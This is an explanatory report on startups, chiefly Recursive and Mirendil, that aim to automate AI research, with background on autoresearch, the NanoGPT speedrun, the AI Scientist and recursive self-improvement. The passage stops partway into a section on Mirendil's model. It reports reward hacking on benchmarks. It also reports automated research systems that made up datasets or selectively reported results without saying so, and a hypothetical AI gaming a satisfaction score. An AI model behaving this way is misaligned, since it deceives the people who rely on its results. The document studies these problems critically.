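# Startups that aim to automate AI research: their strategy, their assumptions and what they could mean for the speed of AI progress

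## What automating AI research means

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about it since the 1960s. In 2026, investors put billions of dollars into young companies that intend to hand most of this work to agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. Established developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are working towards the same goal. How much any of them could speed up AI progress depends first on which steps in developing a model an agent can take over.

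### Building a model, and who decides what

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). To build one, engineers first collect text and code, filter out junk and split the rest into tokens, while researchers decide on the mixture, for instance how much mathematics to include. Researchers then work on the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model, and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. They test variants on small models, because full-size trials cost too much, and research leads choose which to use in the large one.

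Pretraining is the long run in which thousands of chips adjust a model's parameters until it predicts text well. Executives allocate the chips, and engineers keep the run from crashing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such runs can take three months or more. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Staff must choose what to reward. Evaluation happens throughout development and again at the end. Researchers choose the tests, and executives use the results to decide whether to release the model. All of these stages rely on kernels, short low-level programs that tell a graphics processor (GPU) how to carry out one calculation. Kernel engineers have an unusually clear goal, which is to get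 the same output in less time.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides the work of AI research by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. The two roles overlap, but the division matters because automation has gone furthest in engineering. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar pattern in its own work. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals.

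### The research loop, with autoresearch as an example

Most of these stages involve the same cycle: someone has an idea, writes the code for it, runs an experiment, checks the result and picks the next idea. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a very small automated version of this cycle. It consists mainly of three files. The first prepares the data and sets how results are scored, and nobody edits it. The second contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training procedure, and an AI agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions to the agent, which the human writes and revises.

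The agent reads the instructions, changes the training file and trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. It then checks a single number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. If the number has gone down, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old file. It then repeats the process, running about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

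The fixed five-minute limit makes a larger model comparable with a smaller one, or a new optimizer with an old one. But Karpathy admits that the agent finds the best model for five minutes on that particular chip, so people with other hardware cannot compare results.

Karpathy then reported what such a loop had achieved on nanochat, the larger training project from which autoresearch descends. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At autoresearch's pace, 700 attempts would take two and a half days on one GPU. The useful changes were repairs and adjustments rather than new ideas about how to train models. They involved scaling factors, gaps in regularization (techniques against overfitting), attention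 settings, optimizer settings and starting values.

The agent found its changes on a 12-layer model, and they also helped on a 24-layer one, which makes the result more convincing than the 11% alone. Anyone who tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever lowers a noisy number will keep some that only seemed to help by chance, and testing on a different model removes many of those.

Some models could not keep the loop going. In one user's comparison, reported by Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to follow an instruction to loop forever, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours and completed 118 experiments. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure to follow, may explain some of the difference. Karpathy complained that OpenAI's coding tool could not run autoresearch properly as it was then set up.

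*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal survey by Bhavsar from mid-2026, describes nearly all self-improving systems as variants of this loop. They differ in what changes (the model's parameters, code or plain text), in who judges the change, and in whether the goal stays fixed. Bhavsar treats the judge as the most important of these. A capable agent will exploit any flaw in the scoring, raising its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. Autoresearch has only a modest safeguard against it, which is to keep the scoring code in a file the agent is told not to edit.

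### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, offers a way to compare such loops with human effort. Entrants look for the fastest way to train a small language model to a set quality on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes to train. Entrants must match its cross-entropy loss of 3.28 on a held-back portion of FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

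Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 3.28 therefore equals the uncertainty of a choice among e^3.28, or about 27, equally likely tokens. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) states the goal as a probability model that gives the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760).

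The rules, as they stood in early 2025, were short:

- Entrants may not alter the stream of training or validation tokens, though they may change batch size, sequence length and nearly everything about the model.
- Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at a significance level of p < 0.01 that the average loss is 3.28 or lower.
- They may not switch on extra compiler options, some of which save seconds of training at the price of half an hour of preparation.

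One entrant reached 2.77 minutes in January 2025 by changing how the text was split into tokens. Jordan lists the run as interesting but outside the rules.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR sorted the records by how hard the idea behind each one was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for a factor of only about 1.5. In November 2024, for example, a contributor cut the time by 30% by moving the code to a new software library. The one change METR counts as a breakthrough is Muon, a new optimizer that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

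Most of the measured gain came from competent tinkering, the kind of work autoresearch does, but the contribution that mattered most outside the contest was an invention. Both facts affect how valuable it is to automate tinkering.

Progress now takes a lot of human time. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments to take 0.6 seconds off the record, which then stood at 81.2 seconds. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply roughly 16 hours of labour for each further 1% improvement. METR calls its cost estimates highly uncertain.

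AI agents now appear among the record holders. METR found four records up to March 2026 that credit both an AI agent and a human, and a few months later Recursive, one of the new companies, cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026). METR judged that none of the four earlier contributions was a deep idea, although recent human entries looked much the same. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug every human contributor had missed. The public history omits failed attempts, and METR could not establish how much computing power the agents used or how closely people had directed them.

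A small contest is also an imperfect stand-in for work on the largest models, and Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably will not carry over. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the October 2024 version of the code matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test, using $233 of computing instead of $576.

### A whole study: the AI Scientist

In autoresearch and the speedrun, a person chooses the question. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, chooses its own question and also writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues described it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026). It uses existing language models and works in four phases.

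First the system builds a list of research ideas within a given field and drops those that too closely resemble published work. It then runs the experiments. One version starts from code that people supply, while a freer version writes its own code and follows many branches at once. The freer version gets a basic implementation working, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments and finally removes components one by one to see which matter, taking the best branch forward at each step. In the third phase the system writes the paper, searching the literature for citations. In the fourth, an automated reviewer scores the paper.

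The automated reviewer evaluates the papers in this loop. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those made at real conferences and found a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers too recent to have been in the model's training data. Human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment also scored 66%. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans, who rejected far more of the papers that deserved acceptance. A developer who used such a reviewer to select good research would let a lot of weak work through.

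To get human reviews, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but did not know which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it because it had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper.

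An AI-generated paper did pass peer review, but at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The workshop invited negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The team judged that none of its three papers would have met the main conference's standard. It also lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations as frequent faults.

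Some faults do not show in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, gave the freer version of the AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, an invented research problem about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither could draw on remembered results. They found no sign that either system looked at the test data during training. But both sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data they had received, without saying so in the paper. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their final test scores, which favours lucky results. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such problems, it classified 53.7% of cases correctly from the papers alone, barely better than chance, and 81.5% with the full logs and code. The work of checking grows with the number of studies, which matters for anyone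 who plans to run thousands of them automatically.

### Assistance, optimization and recursive self-improvement

People use "AI that improves AI" to mean three different things. The most common is assistance, where a researcher asks an agent to write some code or track down a bug but still chooses the idea and judges the result. The benefit varies a lot. Toner and colleagues quote a machine-learning researcher who said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. They also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

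Autoresearch belongs to a different category, a loop that optimizes a fixed target. It improves only the training file, though it looks more radical than assistance because it can run for days without a person. The model that proposed the 700th change was the same one that proposed the first, with a longer record of what had failed. The subtitle of Latent Space's report, "Sparks of Recursive Self Improvement", is too strong for this evidence.

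Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. If a developer used Karpathy's 20 changes to train the next version of the agent that found them, the agent would have helped build its successor, but a cheaper training run does not by itself make a better researcher. To meet the first definition, the new agent would have to find the next 11% more easily than the old one would have on the same budget. Weco AI's AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent, comes closer to meeting that test than autoresearch does, because the system it improves does research itself.

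In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise hold that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They found no study that demonstrates reliably accelerating self-improvement.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. When Claude writes code that helps train the next Claude, some feedback already exists, even if people choose every goal. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development work while humans still set directions and judge results. It treats this as separate from a future in which the loop closes entirely, but the first alone could speed up AI progress substantially.

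### Good's argument and the idea of takeoff

Recursion attracts so much attention because of an argument made by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In an essay written in 1964 and published in 1965, Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could then do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

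The word "unquestionably" isn't justified. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, the design may take a long time, and each step may be harder than the last. If each improvement took twice as much effort to find as the one before and made the machine only slightly more capable, progress would slow down.

Modern versions of the argument start from weaker assumptions and try to measure what they leave open. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, assume only a system that is good at AI research, not one that surpasses humans at everything. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They define an intelligence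 explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether one would follow depends partly on the returns to research effort, usually written r, and partly on obstacles such as limited computing power for experiments.

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which this happens. Writers call a takeoff fast if they expect it to last months or less, and slow if they expect it to last years. Even a slow takeoff could be very quick compared with the development of other technologies.

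### How the idea came to attract capital

For decades Good's argument had few practical consequences. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. Bhavsar recounts that the proof requirement made it impossible to build in practice. The situation changed in the 2020s, when language models became able to write working code, and testing a change and measuring the result could replace proof.

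In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026 Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported that both startups and large labs were interested in self-improving models, and cited a Bloomberg report that one new company was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion. Autoresearch and the *Nature* paper on the AI Scientist followed in March. By June Recursive had raised $650 million. Bhavsar summarises its thesis as the claim that the human researcher is the bottleneck. If that is right, a young company can make up for a small staff by buying computing power and running agents on it.

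Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to a much wider public. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the prospect distant and quoted the technology analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest "huge seed" rounds had gone to startups working on RSI. According to the policy institute IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

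## Recursive: a system that runs its own experiments

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, a San Francisco company, came out of stealth on May 13, 2026 with $650 million from investors and a plan to automate AI research from end to end. In June it published the first results of a system that runs its own experiments. In October it released a coding model that the system had helped build.

### Founders and funding

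Richard Socher, the chief executive, was previously chief scientist at Salesforce. According to Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, he is best known for founding the early chatbot company You.com and, before that, for working on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, the venture-capital firm formerly called Google Ventures, names seven co-founders. Tim Rocktäschel came from Google DeepMind, Yuandong Tian from Meta's research laboratory and Josh Tobin from OpenAI. The others are Tim Shi, Caiming Xiong, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia who also worked on the AI Scientist. *Jeff Clune CV* dates his founding role to January 2026, four months before the launch.

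GV and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, which valued the company at $4.65 billion. Nvidia and the venture arm of AMD, another chipmaker, also took part. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Recursive had not yet published any concrete technical results, so investors were backing its team and its argument. Its home page then listed a little over 25 staff, which put the valuation at about $180 million per employee.

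On July 28 the company announced a multi-year agreement to run its research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Amazon's press release (2026), the agreement is worth $410 million, or 63% of what Recursive had raised.

### "AI is code, and AI can code"

Socher summed up the argument in a January interview with Axios: "AI is code, and AI can code." Socher added that if someone can close that loop correctly, AI could automate the scientific method. Training programs, data filters and kernels are all code, and agents write code well, so an agent should be able to rewrite the programs that produce agents.

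That is true, but code is only part of a model. Its abilities lie in parameters that come out of long training runs. A researcher can rarely tell whether a change will help just by reading it, so someone has to run the experiment. In *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Socher accepted this in a December conference interview, saying that self-improvement "is on a spectrum" and still needs computing power. The slogan gives good reason to think that agents can do the work between having an idea and testing it, but not that they can pick ideas worth testing.

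Rocktäschel has a different reason for wanting to remove people from the research process. The Decoder reports that he borrows the idea of an "information barrier" from the novelist Stanisław Lem, the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb it or fit it together. More human researchers would not solve this, since each one adds to what the others have to read.

Recursive also argues on its home page that AI-driven processes have replaced hand-designed methods as computing power and data have grown, and it expects the same to happen to research itself. Hand-designed methods have given way in fields such as computer vision, where researchers once wrote rules for detecting edges and shapes, and models now learn their own. But those models had a clear training signal, such as the correct label for a picture. Research as a whole has no equivalent, because the value of an idea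 may not be clear for years.

This helps to explain why Recursive is starting with AI research and plans to move on to every other science later. A computer can train and score a small model within minutes without human help, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. Goals are also harder to state outside a benchmark. In the December interview, Socher gave the example of an AI told to raise a company's customer-satisfaction score. The quickest way is to build a million bots that call the hotline and leave top ratings. If the AI is then told that the ratings must come from real customers, it hands out $1,000 gift certificates.

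### Open-ended search

Several of the founders have spent years working on open-ended algorithms, which are search procedures meant to keep producing new and different solutions instead of settling on one. Recursive models these algorithms on evolution. The company says that both Darwinian and cultural evolution build up an archive of varied discoveries, and that each new discovery draws on earlier ones.

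Karpathy's autoresearch has no such archive, because it discards every change that fails to improve the score. This works well unless a change helps only in combination with another. Suppose the agent tries a larger model that would learn more from each batch of text but runs too slowly to train on much text in five minutes. The score gets worse, so the loop discards the larger model. Twenty experiments later, the agent finds a faster way to do one of the calculations, which would have made the larger model worthwhile. The agent may try that model again, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

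An open-ended search would have kept the larger model. In a typical version, the program picks one or more designs from its archive, has a language model alter or combine them, and tests the result. It adds the new design to the archive if it beats similar entries or differs enough from all of them. Quality-diversity algorithms, a speciality of the founders, divide the possible designs into niches, such as small and fast or large and slow, and keep the best design in each. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that Clune worked on, did something similar with coding agents that rewrite their own code.

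Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the company's system in similar terms. Given a target, the system runs the whole research loop by itself and validates each result before moving on. It follows many lines of research at once over long periods, keeps useful context from earlier experiments and combines promising branches.

A wider search spends more computing power on branches that lead nowhere, and it is more likely to turn up changes that look good only by chance. If a system tried 1,000 changes that made no real difference, ordinary variation between runs would still make the best of them look about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. Recursive therefore has to check its results more carefully as it widens its search.

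Evolution is also a strange model for a system with a target. Natural selection had no goal, and it took billions of years. Socher told the December audience that people define both the rewards and the environments in which Recursive's AI improves itself. The system may be free to use unexpected methods, but people still choose its goals. The June system optimized fixed targets, so it falls under optimization in the distinction between assistance, optimization and recursive self-improvement.

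### The results of June 2026

On June 11, Recursive published results on three benchmarks and released files from the runs so that others could inspect them. It described the results as early. The last column of the table below shows each gain as a share of the previous best.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Validation bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% |
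| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds of training to reach a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score over 235 kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 7.9% |

The first benchmark is Karpathy's five-minute, one-GPU task. Recursive compared its system with autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had been improving the same training file together. That is a much stronger baseline than Karpathy's single overnight run.

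Before comparing solutions, Recursive removed what it calls minor reward hacks from the community's best one. It then ran that solution with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training, and averaged the results. Recursive's own system had searched on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the team moved the finished solution to a newer B200 to match the chip used for the public results. The move probably worked against Recursive, because a search under a five-minute limit favours solutions that suit the chip it runs on. But the company decided for itself what counted as a hack in a rival's work, which is one reason the released files matter.

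A drop of 0.0263 bits per byte means that, if the two models were used to compress a million bytes of text, Recursive's would need about 114,000 bytes and the community's about 117,000. The gain is easier to see in training time. Recursive's solution matched the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result in roughly 23% less time than the community's best did. The system made many changes, including to the architecture, the attention settings, the optimizer and the compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from giving the model a richer memory for the most recent stretch of text.

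Karpathy's starting file already contained a good deal of expert design, so Recursive also tried a much weaker one, a plain transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The system improved it from 1.059 bits per byte to 0.9344, narrowly beating the community's 0.9372 but falling well short of the 0.9109 it reached from Karpathy's file. The better starting point still made a difference of 0.0235 bits per byte at the end of the search, nearly as much as Recursive's 0.0263 lead over the community.

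The speedrun result is simpler, a 2.2-second cut in the record time. Wang gives the new record as 77.34 seconds and Recursive gives it as 77.5, but the gain is under 3% either way.

The task in SOL-ExecBench is to speed up GPU kernels. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest performance the hardware could allow, and a score of 1.0 represents an estimate of that limit. Recursive's system closed 18% of the remaining gap to 1.0, reducing it from 0.301 to 0.246. This result can't be used to work out how much sooner a real training run would finish, because the score is not a running time and an average over 235 kernels can hide large gains on a few of them.

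Recursive says that in all three cases its system checked results for reward hacks and for variation between runs before counting them as progress. It says it chose these benchmarks because they have clear metrics, fast feedback, fairly low noise and scoring programs that engineers can harden against cheating. Those features make the benchmarks a sensible place to start, but they also mean that an automated system should do unusually well on them.

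### Years of human work?

In the AWS announcement, Socher said the company had already shown that its system "can outperform years of human optimization". Only the speedrun result can support the word "years". Karpathy published autoresearch in March 2026, so the community that Recursive beat on that task had worked on it for about three months at most, and had also used hundreds of agents.

The 79.7-second speedrun record that Recursive beat was at most about three months old, because METR's review listed the best time in March as 1.43 minutes, or about 86 seconds. Amazon's press release calls it "a two-year human leaderboard record", but the two years are the age of the leaderboard. The leaderboard was also not purely human, since METR had found four earlier records that credited an agent along with a person.

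Contestants had cut the time from about 86 seconds to 79.7 in those three months or so, and at that pace they would have needed around five weeks to cut another 2.2 seconds, a gain of 2.8%. METR's interviews with two contributors give a lower estimate of roughly 16 hours of labour for each further 1%. At that rate, one skilled person would need about 45 hours, a little over a working week, to achieve the same gain. This estimate is rough, and later gains are usually harder, so the true figure could be several times higher, though still far less than years of work.

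The result still deserves some credit. Recursive cut nearly four times as much from the record as the three Yale students had shortly before. METR also values public contests like this one because the task resembles real AI research and agents can be compared with people over time. A system that can improve on the work of dozens of motivated experts is useful, even if the improvement is small.

The run from the plain transformer comes closer to what Socher claimed, since the system had to put together a good training method for itself. Recursive does not present the run as proof of independent rediscovery, because the language models inside the system may have known many public techniques, including ones from autoresearch@home. The company also notes that the final solution differed from the community's in several ways. Remembering the right technique and making it work with a dozen others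 takes skill, and many human researchers spend much of their time on it. But a system that relies on published ideas will have fewer of them to use as it moves beyond what people have published.

The comparison also leaves out cost. Recursive hopes to replace researchers with computing power, so the gain per dollar matters more than the record, but its table of results lists scores without the number of experiments or the computing power used. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour per GPU, 100 GPUs would run 28,800 in a day, compared with the roughly 700 changes in Karpathy's best-known run. Beating the community with a few thousand experiments would be impressive, but if the system needed a few million, the result would mainly show what a large budget can buy.

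The system's discoveries may also not work outside the settings where it found them. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports tests of 18 models on a version of the speedrun, says its team has no strong conviction that methods from such contests scale up or would be used in real training.

### Flint, and whether the loop has closed

On October 21, Recursive released its next result, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. *Introducing Flint* describes the project as a practical test of Recursive's research system, which the company now called the Eureka Machine. In a July talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Socher had used that phrase for a machine that would one day make nearly all of humanity's inventions.

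Recursive says its staff and agents built Flint from scratch in less than four months, and that the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part, including the data, the training methods and the software that runs the model. Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it divides much of its network into separate blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 40 billion parameters but activates 2.5 billion at a time.

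The account of Flint's speed shows most clearly what the system did. The system started with a design of 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried different numbers and sizes of experts. The design it chose has more total parameters but uses 17% fewer for each token. Recursive says this design was projected to give the best mix of speed and coding ability among those the system tested.

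After training, the system looked for ways to store the parameters with fewer bits, a process called quantization. It cut the output layer, which produces the final scores for each possible next token, to 4 bits per number. Engineers usually keep that layer at higher precision because errors there directly affect the result. But in a model with so few active parameters, the output layer makes up a large share of what the chip must read for every token, so shrinking it saves a lot of time. To recover accuracy, the system trained the compressed model on a selection of that model's own answers, with the 16-bit original as teacher. This took just over half as many training steps as the company's comparison method, and the final version scored within 0.7 points of the original. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, repeats Socher's figure that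 the low-bit work made Flint 71% smaller. That would take it from about 80 gigabytes to 23, small enough for a well-equipped laptop.

Finally, the system wrote kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. Constantin reports that, according to Nvidia, this code made Flint 55% faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark machines without any change to the model. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, so the figure is not fully independent, but it does isolate one contribution of the system. Recursive's headline claim, that Flint runs more than five times as fast as some models with similar coding scores, is weaker evidence of the system's contribution, because those models use all of their 25 to 40 billion parameters for every token. Any mixture-of-experts model of Flint's size would have a large speed advantage over them.

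Flint scores well for its size. 杨 (2026) reports in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that it scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test of complex software-engineering tasks. In Recursive's own tests, it leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters. The company averaged at least five attempts on these agentic tests and cut off internet access for the software-engineering ones. On another test, where it allowed access, it counted any answer the model had looked up as a failure. Recursive advises users to break complex work into smaller tasks, since Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

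Flint is in one way better evidence of automated research than the June benchmarks, because building a usable model involves many more decisions than a speedrun does, and they have to work together. But it is also weaker evidence, because "helped develop" could cover anything from choosing the architecture to tuning a few settings under close direction. Recursive could settle how much its system contributed by having a second team build a similar model with ordinary coding agents on the same budget, or by publishing a log of which decisions people made. The clearest contributions it describes are again in areas such as kernels and quantization, where a computer can score each attempt.

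A week before the release, *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article about the field's funding on the Chinese business site Huxiu, said that no company had yet closed the loop and that even Recursive had produced nothing verifiable. The second claim was too harsh, because the June files were already open to inspection. The first is still true after Flint. Recursive did not release its own model until October, so the June system probably ran on other developers' models, and it improved small training programs and kernels, not itself.

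Recursive presents Flint as a starting point and says it wants a research process that improves with each model it produces. It could test whether this happens by putting Flint or a successor inside the Eureka Machine and repeating the June benchmarks on the same computing budget. If the new system did better than the old one, the company would have its first evidence that its models can improve the process that produces them.

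## Mirendil and Discovery Loop: small teams multiplied by agents

Recursive hopes to take people out of the research process, but in the work Mirendil and Discovery Loop have shown so far, a few skilled people choose the goals and direct many agents. Mirendil, which has raised $1.2 billion, has described in some detail how one researcher trained a large model this way. Discovery Loop has raised the same amount, but it is younger and has given only a few figures about its productivity.

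### Mirendil's founders and funding

Behnam Neyshabur, Mirendil's chief executive, and Harsh Mehta, its chief technology officer, met at Google in 2019. At Google DeepMind, Neyshabur co-led Blueshift, the team behind the mathematical language model Minerva, and both founders worked on reasoning and coding for Gemini, Google's main family of models. They moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026).

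Their jobs at Anthropic were even closer to what Mirendil does now. Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's investors, writes in *Mirendil building the system that builds systems* that Neyshabur co-led a team called Discovery, which aimed to build an AI scientist, while Mehta started and led the effort to automate AI research itself. Mehta also built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, according to 凤凰网's article on the company, *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026).

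Mirendil announced a $200 million seed round on June 24, 2026. Kleiner Perkins and Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which valued the company at $1 billion before it had a product. On November 12 it announced a $1 billion Series A led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital. The company did not disclose a new valuation (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026), but MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $5 billion. Mirendil had about 20 staff in October, so the reported valuation is roughly $250 million per employee, compared with about $180 million at Recursive's launch.

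The founders argue that the large labs already use their models to build better ones, and keep this ability to themselves. Dina adds that the labs' terms of service stop outsiders from doing the same. Mirendil wants to sell the ability to everyone else. In June its ambitions sounded much like Recursive's. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) described the goal as an AI system that could upgrade itself autonomously. In the first results, four months later, a person was involved in every important decision.

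### One researcher and an empty repository

In late October Mirendil published an account of how it had pretrained Mirendil-Base, a large model for coding. It gave the job to a single researcher, who had to start from an empty repository and could not use an existing pretraining framework. The researcher could use only general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which supply the basic operations of machine learning. Popular open-source projects served as examples.

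The researcher and the agents first had to build the training system, including the software that spreads the work over many chips, the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the pipeline that turns raw files into training data. Mirendil says agents wrote more than 99% of the project's code.

All the training data came from public sources, mainly code on GitHub, web pages and open datasets. Mirendil says it bought no data, used no synthetic data (text or code that an AI model generates for training) and did no distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Synthetic data or distillation would have let Mirendil-Base gain ability from a model that a much larger team had built. It probably gained some anyway, because AI wrote a lot of recent public code.

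The agents then ran small experiments to compare designs, and when something failed they worked out why. The researcher decided which approaches to try and which results to trust, and stepped in when necessary. The full-size pretraining run came after these experiments. The company, quoted by 凤凰网, credits its efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture, other data improvements, and faster kernels.

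The project took three and a half months and less than $10 million of computing. That figure covers the agents' usage, data processing, the small experiments and the final run, whereas the usual figure for a new model covers only the final run.

Mirendil says only that the model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, a range too wide to show how much training the money paid for. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token of text. On the same budget, a model with 100 billion active parameters could therefore be trained on five times as much text as one with 500 billion.

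### What one person replaced

Training a model of this size normally takes at least several dozen people, according to 凤凰网, and the largest companies use hundreds. If each member of a 50-person team cost $1 million a year, the team would have cost about $14.6 million over three and a half months, more than the project's entire computing bill. For a company of 20 people, a saving that large could determine whether the project happens at all.

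But Mirendil may not have finished any sooner by using fewer people. A team of 50 might also have taken three and a half months, or less. The 99% figure doesn't settle this, because having agents write most of the code may not speed up research much when the experiments take just as long to run. If agents do let one person lead a project like this, a company that can pay for the chips can run more projects at once. Mirendil was already training two larger models in October.

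The comparison with a normal team also makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Pretraining teams at the large labs invent new methods, serve products in many languages and manage much bigger training runs. Mirendil's researcher could start from methods that such teams had already published, and had colleagues from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. 凤凰网 similarly argues that few engineers could direct agents through a project like this one.

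Still, the project was a harder test than autoresearch, in which agents found 20 small improvements to a single training file. Here the agents had to build a complete system that worked at full size and keep a large body of code consistent over three months. A mistake in the data pipeline could ruin a run weeks later.

Mirendil says that its own models will help to build the next one. This suggests that the agents used to build Mirendil-Base ran on other developers' models, and that no Mirendil model has yet helped to build its successor. The company says it has not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, though it believes it is closer than before. In the terms used earlier, Mirendil-Base is an example of assistance on an unusually large scale.

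### Second of five models

Mirendil tested the finished model on seven code repositories published after its training ended, so it could not have memorised them. Mirendil measured performance in bits per byte, as autoresearch does. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) lists the averages. The third column below converts each average into the size to which the model could compress a million bytes of code.

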